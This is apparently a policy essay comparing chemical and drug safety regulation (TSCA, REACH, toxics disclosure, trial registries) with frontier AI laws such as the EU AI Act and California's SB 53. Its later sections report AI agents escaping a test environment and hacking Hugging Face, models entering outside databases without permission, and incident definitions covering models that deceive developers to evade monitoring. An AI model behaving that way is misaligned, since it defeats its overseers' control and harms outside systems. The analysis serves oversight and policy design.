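A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4, declining to provide the unredacted report. White said the missing information could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

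The concern about rivals is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build models could intensify the race that worries Anthropic. But it justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, not from every public authority. Drug companies give the FDA manufacturing secrets that rivals would value highly, and the law forbids FDA officials to reveal them. OpenAI has agreed that Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is part of the organization under review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive the full reports too.

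## Who must produce the safety data: chemicals

The dispute over METR's report concerned evidence that Anthropic already had. With industrial chemicals, the main problem has been that safety evidence was never produced, because no law required it. Tens of thousands of these chemicals go into paints, plastics, furniture and cleaning fluids. The United States and the European Union both tried to control the dangerous ones, but American law left most of the burden of proof with the government, while European law moved much of it to the companies.

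### The 1976 law

In 1971 the White House's environmental advisers proposed standards that a new chemical would have to meet before sale, much as drugs do. Applegate (2008) recounts in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* that they did not want the public to serve "as a laboratory for discovering adverse health effects". Congress passed a much weaker law in 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). O'Reilly (2010), who was one of industry's negotiators, recalls in *What REACH can teach us about TSCA* that they won the key arguments over its wording. O'Reilly adds that the decades since "have not shown TSCA to be a triumph for anyone".

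Under the act, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and hand over whatever it already knew about the risks, but it did not have to produce any new data. If the EPA did not act within 90 days, the company could go ahead, much as drug companies could before 1962. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included any health or safety test data. Companies had a reason not to test, because a test that found tumors would give the EPA a reason to intervene.

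The rules for older chemicals were weaker still. Congress grandfathered about 62,000 of them, meaning it exempted them from the notices because they were already on the market. To order tests on one of them, the EPA had to write a formal regulation. It also had to show that the existing data were inadequate and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. For an untested chemical, the EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would supply it. Instead of showing risk, the agency could show that companies made a lot of the chemical and that many people were exposed to it, but it often lacked those data too. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

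Grandfathering also protects old products from better ones. Suppose a factory can buy a year's supply of an old solvent for 100 or a new one for 95. The old solvent causes harm worth 30 to workers and neighbors, and the new one causes harm worth 5. If only the new solvent needs a safety test, which adds 20 to its price, the factory will buy the old one for 100 rather than the new one for 115. Including the harm, the old solvent costs society 130, while the new one would have cost 120. If both solvents needed the test, the old one's price would rise to 120, and the factory would switch to the new one.

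European countries had a similar arrangement from 1981. They required tests on new substances sold in quantities as small as 10 kilograms a year but exempted about 100,000 existing ones. Twenty years later, according to a European Commission white paper, companies had introduced only about 2,700 new substances, and the old ones made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market. The exemption can't fully explain that share, because cheap bulk chemicals tend to be old anyway, but it meant that the tests missed most of what people were exposed to.

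### The asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been an easy case under TSCA, because scientists had studied it thoroughly. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

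Two years later, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The decision depended on a phrase in the statute, which required the EPA to protect people adequately by "the least burdensome requirements". The judges ranked the EPA's options by burden, with warning labels near the bottom and a total ban at the top. Under their reading, the EPA could ban a product only after calculating the costs and benefits of each less burdensome option and showing that none would reduce the risk enough. The agency had compared a ban only with taking no further action.

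Some of the court's criticisms were fair. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. By the EPA's own figures, pipe accounted for more than a quarter of the rule's cost but about 2 percent of the lives saved. Without the pipe ban, the rule would have cost roughly $2 million to $4 million per life saved.

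The EPA had also made its case look weaker than it was. It counted only the lives saved over 13 years, although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, and then relied on later, uncounted lives to justify the most expensive parts of the ban. The court refused to let those uncounted benefits outweigh the calculated costs. A longer calculation might have satisfied the judges on this point, but the EPA would still have had to work through the less burdensome alternatives to a ban separately for brake linings, gaskets and every other product.

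Ten years of work on asbestos had not been enough to support a ban, so the EPA had little hope of banning a chemical with no data. Rothschild (2024) writes that many people came to regard the law as a dead letter and that the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it. Applegate reports that the agency turned mainly to voluntary programs rather than risk further defeats in court.

### Replacing one hazard with another

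The Fifth Circuit also faulted the EPA for refusing to consider the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. The EPA had argued that it should not delay acting on a serious, well-known danger until it had measured the risk of every substitute.

Experience with other chemicals shows why the court's worry was reasonable. Bisphenol A (BPA), which can disrupt hormones, was long the usual developer in heat-sensitive receipt paper. The EU restricted this use from 2020, and many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical. In 2023 the EU added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern, partly because it also disrupts hormones. This kind of replacement is common because a molecule that does the same job often has a similar structure, which can cause similar harm. The newer molecule looks safer mainly because fewer people have studied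 it.

But making the regulator investigate every substitute first, as the court wanted, can make things worse, because the less anyone knows about the substitutes, the longer the old product stays on sale. A better answer is to make companies test the substitute to the same standard as the product it replaces. Regulators can also restrict a whole family of related chemicals at once. This stops companies from replacing a restricted chemical with a close relative, though it may also take some harmless chemicals off the market.

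### The 2016 amendments in court

In 2016 Congress stopped requiring the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule. It also let the agency order tests directly, without first showing that a chemical might be dangerous, and required it to decide on each new chemical before a company could make it. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) notes that the agency must now also review existing chemicals and restrict those that pose too great a risk. In the same act, Congress settled the overlap with state chemical laws through a compromise.

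The work went slowly, and by the end of 2024 the EPA had issued final restrictions on only five of the first ten chemicals it had reviewed. One rule banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that another rule banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including a worker exposure limit of 2 parts per million. The existing workplace limit was 25 parts per million.

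The Fifth Circuit struck down the methylene chloride rule in September 2026. The EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, but the court held that the agency must find an unreasonable risk in each use it restricts. The court also rejected the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. The 2016 amendments removed the words "least burdensome" from the act, but they still allow restrictions only to the extent necessary to remove the unreasonable risk, and the court read that as a real limit. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, stresses that the EPA must support its decisions with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most federal agencies face. The amendments made it much easier for the EPA to get data, but the agency still bears most of the burden of proof.

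The asbestos ban survived because none of its challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them. The Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge on that ground in November, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). The industry groups had devoted only two sentences of their opening brief to showing injury. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The court did not consider whether the ban was justified, so the ruling gives the EPA little help in defending its next rule.

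Congress considered changing the law again in 2026. A House draft would have sped up the approval of new chemicals and narrowed the concerns the EPA could raise about them (Bloomberg Law, *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law*, 2026). A Senate draft dealt mainly with new chemicals and would have renewed the EPA's power to charge companies fees for 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). Congress postponed both drafts as the midterm elections approached and extended the fees only to December 11 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Aidala, in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), thinks the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but expects no larger changes from it.

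### No data, no market

After studying what had gone wrong with TSCA, the EU adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) in 2006. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit safety data. Without a registration, it cannot legally sell the substance. The more it makes or imports each year, the more data it must submit.

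| Tonnes a year per company | What the file generally contains |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties and short-term tests, such as skin irritation, genetic damage in bacteria and harm to water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | Also a 28-day animal study, a first check for effects on reproduction, and a written safety assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | Also a 90-day animal study, tests for harm to unborn young, and long-term tests on aquatic life |
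| Over 1,000 | Also further studies of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer |

Basing the duty to test on tonnage solves the circular problem in the American law, because a company already knows how much it sells and no one has to show first that the substance may be dangerous. The tonnage bands also keep the cost of testing roughly in proportion to sales. Companies that sell the same substance share their data and split the cost, which avoids repeating tests on animals.

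REACH covered old substances as well as new ones. The largest-volume and some of the most hazardous old substances had to be registered by 2010, and the rest by 2013 or 2018, which ended grandfathering. The rules for new substances became lighter, because testing now began at one tonne instead of 10 kilograms.

Registration is a much weaker check than the FDA's approval of a drug. The European Chemicals Agency checks that a file is complete, and the company can then sell the substance without waiting for officials to judge it safe. To restrict a use, the authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk. The burden shifts fully to companies only for certain substances of very high concern, which they may not use after a set date without specific permission. Applegate therefore argues that REACH shares many of TSCA's basic ideas, including attention to risk and cost, even though it is often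 the reverse of TSCA.

### What REACH achieved

By the last deadline in 2018, companies had registered 21,551 substances, more than a hundred times the number on which the EPA had ordered tests in the American law's first three decades. The comparison somewhat overstates REACH's advantage, because a registration can rely on old studies or on tests of a similar chemical, while an American test order required new testing. Even so, regulators now had a file on nearly every substance sold in large quantities.

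Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened the registration files for the highest-volume substances and reported in 2015 that more than half lacked required data on at least one point. The original regulation required the European agency to examine only 5 percent of files closely. When the agency found a gap, it usually ordered the company to supply the missing study. Only national governments could impose fines. If a company had a 5 percent chance of being ordered to run a missing test, it could expect to save 95 percent of the test's cost by leaving it out. In 2020 the EU raised the share of files to be checked to 20 percent. The Council of the EU still lists the quality of registration files among the gaps that a revision of REACH was supposed to close.

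The Commission forecast in 2003 that REACH would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion directly over 11 years, and that the total could reach €5.2 billion including its customers' costs. It suggested that the health benefits might reach €50 billion over 30 years, a tenth of which would roughly cover even the highest cost. But the benefit figure was an illustration based on assumed reductions in disease, and it is very hard to measure how many cancers are prevented when a company chooses another solvent.

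Safety data are useful only if somebody acts on them. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022, with six more in the final stages. The EU is moving faster than the EPA, but slowly relative to the number of substances, which exceeds 20,000.

The evidence on how REACH affected innovation is mixed. In a 2012 evaluation for the Commission, some companies said they had moved researchers from new products to paperwork, and others said that better information about their chemicals had given them ideas. These are companies' own accounts, with no comparison group like the blood cancers in Budish and colleagues' study, so they can't show whether REACH increased or reduced innovation overall. They also provide little evidence on whether it turned research toward safer chemicals.

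The European Commission's own scrutiny board rejected a first version of the planned REACH revision in September 2025, and on April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced that there would be no proposal (National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). The Commission instead intends to simplify parts of the system through committee procedures and improve enforcement at the borders (SCI's *EU REACH regulation*). The chemical industry welcomed the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a campaign group's count of 93 meetings between the Commission and industry, compared with 14 for civil society. Industry had more access by that count, but legal certainty was also a plausible reason to leave the law alone. REACH's basic duty to supply data remains in force.

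### Tonnage and computation

Dodds's 2020 thought experiment, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI*, suggested that companies should register certain AI systems, such as facial recognition, with a standard set of test results, and share the cost of testing. Legislators have since tied duties to compute, much as chemical rules tie them to tonnage. Under the EU's AI Act, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, starts at 10²⁶ and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

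A common approximation for the computation used to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of numerical settings in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, which the company published in 2024, has 405 billion settings and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold and well below California's. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need 800 years to perform 10²⁵ of them, so a developer would use something like 10,000 such chips for a month.

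Compute shares the most useful feature of tonnage, which is that a developer knows the figure without testing for danger. Officials can therefore require a test of whether a model could help build a weapon without first proving that it could. A law that applied only to models already shown to be dangerous would repeat the mistake of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act.

But tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, since a substance sold by the thousand tonnes will reach more people than one sold by the kilogram, and it doesn't measure how poisonous the substance is. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do and doesn't measure how many people use it. So a chemical moves into a higher band as its sales grow, but a model stays where it was even if its users grow from a hundred to a hundred million.

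The AI Act partly makes up for this. The Commission can move a model that falls below the threshold into the higher category because of its abilities or its number of users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose the risks the Act is concerned with, but it must provide the evidence. REACH has a similar arrangement, in which a simple number starts the process and a company must justify any exception.

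As algorithms improve, developers can train capable models with less compute than a fixed threshold, and as budgets grow, ordinary models exceed it. No single threshold can correct both errors, so regulators also need a direct measure of ability. Chemical regulators have less trouble with fixed thresholds, because a tonne of benzene is as toxic now as it was in 2006.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

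All developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on their models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these requirements. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

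A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must also notify the Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by red teaming, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

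As with registration under REACH, no official has to approve the model before release. The developer prepares its own evidence, and the Commission may examine it later. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The chemicals agency never had a penalty like that, and the threat of such a fine should make developers less willing to submit incomplete evidence and wait for the Commission to ask for more.

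A large fine deters companies from submitting inadequate safety data only if officials can recognize it. REACH relies on internationally agreed methods for most of its tests, so an official can see that a 90-day study is missing or too short. The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but as the previous sections described, experts disagree about what makes a good evaluation. A developer could submit hundreds of pages without answering any of the important questions, and the Commission might struggle to prove a violation. Agreed test methods would probably improve these files more than higher fines would.

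Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. This two-year exemption is short compared with the decades that American chemicals received, and it matters less because developers replace their models so quickly. But an open model such as Llama 3.1 can stay in use for years, whatever its developer later files. A developer can also keep improving an old model instead of training a new one. The Commission's guidelines treat later work on the same large training run as part of the same model, so an upgraded version might keep the original's extra time. If so, the exemption would give developers a reason to build on old models, much as TSCA gave factories a reason to keep buying old solvents.

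The bisphenol problem could also arise with AI models. If the Commission ordered one model off the market, its developer could offer a similar model under a different name, and customers could switch to a rival's model with the same dangerous ability. An order would therefore do more good if it applied to every model with that ability, just as a restriction on a family of chemicals applies to every chemical in it.

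### A product whose properties change

A chemical's properties do not change after it is tested. If one company establishes that a solvent damages the liver, the result holds for every other company that sells it, so firms can share a single file. We can learn little about one developer's AI model from tests of a competitor's, and new tools or fine-tuning can soon make the results out of date even for the model tested. A developer can add a tool, or give a model more time to work on each problem, without using any more computation for training.

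Further training is also hard to catch with a compute rule, because the amount of computation in a change is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. In one experiment, a model recommended a hitman after being fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. At 500 tokens each, that would be 3 million tokens, or about one five-millionth of the data used to train Llama 3.1. The rule does spare thousands of small businesses from paperwork they could not manage.

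A company can update its file on a chemical when the tonnage goes up. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life, but those developers have to judge for themselves when a change is big enough to justify new tests.

The methylene chloride ruling suggests another difficulty for any similar American law. The EPA had a list of 53 uses for one solvent, and the court required it to justify its restrictions for each use. Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose model, which the same customer might use for both tax advice and programming. If Congress wants an agency to be able to restrict a model because of its capabilities, the statute will have to say that the agency may judge the model as a whole.

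## Public disclosure and incident reporting

Regulators have often been slow to act on the safety data that chemical companies send them. A law can instead require companies to publish what they do, so that other people can respond. Such a law does not limit how much of a chemical a factory can release, but once the figures are public, investors may sell the company's shares, neighbors may campaign against it, and buyers may switch suppliers. The company's managers may also learn for the first time how much material they are wasting.

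In the worked example, the firm skipped the test because it bore too little of the harm. Public disclosure can make the firm bear more of that harm without a court or inspector, but only if the people it depends on read the disclosed figures and care about them.

### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, and killed thousands of people. The company made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia, where another leak the following August sent more than a hundred people to the hospital. Americans who lived near such plants had no easy way to find out which chemicals the plants held or released. In 1986 Congress passed a right-to-know law that created the Toxics Release Inventory.

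The law originally covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. A plant has to report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. For each chemical, the plant tells the EPA how many pounds it released into the air, water and ground, and how many it sent elsewhere as waste. The EPA publishes the figures for each plant. Most of these releases were legal and remained legal under the law.

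The inventory's first figures came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. It also found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of the release, after adjusting for the wider market. For a company worth $1 billion, that would be only 0.4 percent. But investors already knew that chemical companies pollute, so the fall reflects only how much worse the news was than they had expected.

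Shareholders could have sold for financial reasons alone, because high pollution figures suggested future cleanup bills, lawsuits and stricter rules. American law already allowed for all three, so disclosure probably owed some of its effect to those other laws.

*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. Comparing companies within an industry helps rule out causes that affected the whole industry, such as a new regulation. But these companies may have had unusually wasteful plants, which they could have cleaned up cheaply and might have cleaned up anyway.

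There is less evidence on how people living near the plants respond to the Toxics Release Inventory. Earlier studies found that it did not change household behavior, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that people revised their beliefs about local pollution when the EPA added new data. Local newspapers help the figures reach residents. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012), a study of 25,523 plants, found that a plant's emissions got more coverage when more newspapers were nearby.

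### How much of the decline was real

Reported toxic releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999, and many people credited the Toxics Release Inventory. But plants report their own figures, which they may estimate rather than measure. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings.

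The reporting thresholds also distort the total. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting, and all its releases of that chemical then disappear from the data. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts. A company can also improve its figures by switching to an unlisted chemical or by replacing 1,000 pounds of a mild poison with 100 pounds of a potent one, though either change may leave the neighbors worse off.

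Even the real reductions may have had other causes. Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and equipment that removes one pollutant often removes others. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005) questioned the common belief that disclosure caused the decline, and used differences among state rules to examine what oil refineries were responding to. Disclosure very likely caused some of the decline, since the companies that investors punished cut more than their peers, but the 40 percent figure is a poor measure of how much.

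### Trials that nobody reported

People can be badly misled when companies choose which results to publish, as has happened in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in the FDA's files with what appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read every article would have believed that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when only 51 percent had.

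Registration makes selective reporting of clinical trials easier to detect. Before a trial begins, its sponsor enters it in a public registry and names the outcome it will measure. Anyone can then see if the results never appear or if the published article reports a different outcome. The United States opened its registry in 2000, and leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of most drug trials to post their results, usually within a year of finishing.

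*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers in the later trials had named their outcomes in advance, so they couldn't look for more flattering ones afterward. Better routine care may also have left new treatments less room to help, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

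The duty to post results worked less well, because for years nobody enforced it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 41 percent of them by the deadline and for 64 percent by the time of the study. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to report but had not yet fined any.

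Reports of side effects have even larger gaps. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that typically 94 percent of side effects went unreported. Doctors in the United States report voluntarily, but a drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning about a serious side effect that the label does not mention. The company must report it whether or not it thinks the drug was to blame, so the FDA learns of suspected side effects before anyone has proved that the drug caused them.

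### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is the first American law to require disclosure about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

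The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

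The main duties fall on large developers, those above the law's thresholds for both training compute and yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages models it uses internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

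The law doesn't specify what developers must promise in their frameworks, but it makes those promises binding. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about complying with it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the main change for them is that they now risk a penalty if they ignore those frameworks. John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

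But binding promises also give a developer a reason to promise less, or to promise it vaguely. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. An outside group could hardly have made the accusation without a published framework, but OpenAI had both written the rule and explained what it meant. A developer is also allowed to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

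SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities, or to someone in the company who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed the protections. An engineer in another role who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct but may not help when the conduct is dangerous but legal.

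According to an analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers also cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes, so damage to its reputation is likely to matter far more than the penalty.

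### The breach that nobody had to report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. For example, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights under this rule only if someone died or was hurt as a result. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

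In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that, under this definition, the breach arguably fell outside the law. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to solve their task. It was harder still to show that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. A state official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

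Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behavior implies about future risk, until they have the details a report would supply. The 1976 chemicals law had the same circular flaw. A rule like the one for drug side effects would avoid the circularity by requiring a report whenever a model did something serious and unexpected, whatever the cause.

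The public knows about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let METR and Redwood Research investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by mid-November, including wider incident reporting and auditors inside the companies (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In early December, lawmakers proposed the Assure Act, which would put outside auditors in the major companies and extend the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, 2026,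 *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### After the first year

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If governments act too soon, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. During its first year, according to the report, models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, documenting risks that had been hypothetical. The report concludes that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and needs better ways to evaluate models.

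The year's most important evidence therefore came largely from outside the law's reporting system. It is also hard for the public to judge how well that system works, because incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblower reports are all exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents, but it will be anonymized and combine all companies. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the 2025 expert report had suggested a more open public registry of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medicines.

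Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The statute gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or repeat its tests, so the state must mostly trust what developers report. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the 2025 report, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's practical effect would depend heavily on how the state enforced it. The drug trial registry supports his point, since more than a third of overdue results were still missing while the FDA fined nobody.

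### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy most of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident, so they would probably have missed the same breach that California's law did. Davis Polk and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main differences.

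| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers must register | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

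New York's financial regulator will run a new office that can write detailed rules and charge large developers for its costs. The office may therefore be able to ask for fuller reports without new legislation, though it can't change the definition of an incident.

Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the act, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. This should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework. But the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors falsified readings. Illinois does forbid the developer and auditor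 from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result.

These laws may not last, because the federal government is trying to displace state rules on AI. But according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the laws' common elements are already inspiring a possible federal bill.

### Who would react, and to what number

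Investors reacted badly to disclosures of toxic releases partly because emissions were waste and a likely source of lawsuits. AI disclosures can have the opposite effect. If a developer reports that its model can find flaws in every major operating system, shareholders may be pleased, since customers will pay for the same skill. Investors have more reason to worry about a loss of control over a model, but only if they expect the company to pay for the damage.

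Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the family living beside the plant. A catastrophe could hurt people anywhere, so few of them have a particular reason to read a safety framework. Business customers are more likely to act on disclosures, because many can switch models quickly and unreliable models hurt them directly. Like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model, they are a useful check on everyday failures, but a bank choosing a chatbot has little reason to pay extra for a lower risk of biological attack.

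Employees may be the closest equivalent in AI to the neighbors of a chemical plant. They are well informed, developers compete hard to hire them, and they can leave. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. So far, though, the clearest response to disclosure has come from politicians, who can act on a single alarming story. Investors and customers need figures that let them compare companies.

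The Toxics Release Inventory reported releases in pounds. This is a crude measure because it treats mild and potent poisons alike, but it is the same at every plant, so anyone could rank a state's plants by how much they released. SB 53 produces no comparable measure. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and chooses its own tests, so one company's "high" risk may be another's "medium". Compute is easy to compare across models but is a poor guide to how they behave.

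Incident counts are more promising. States could require every developer to report how often, per million hours of work, its models entered outside systems without permission, escaped a test environment or tampered with monitoring. The rate matters because five escapes in a thousand hours are far more worrying than five in a billion. The kind of work also matters, since a model under attack by testers will misbehave more than one sorting invoices.

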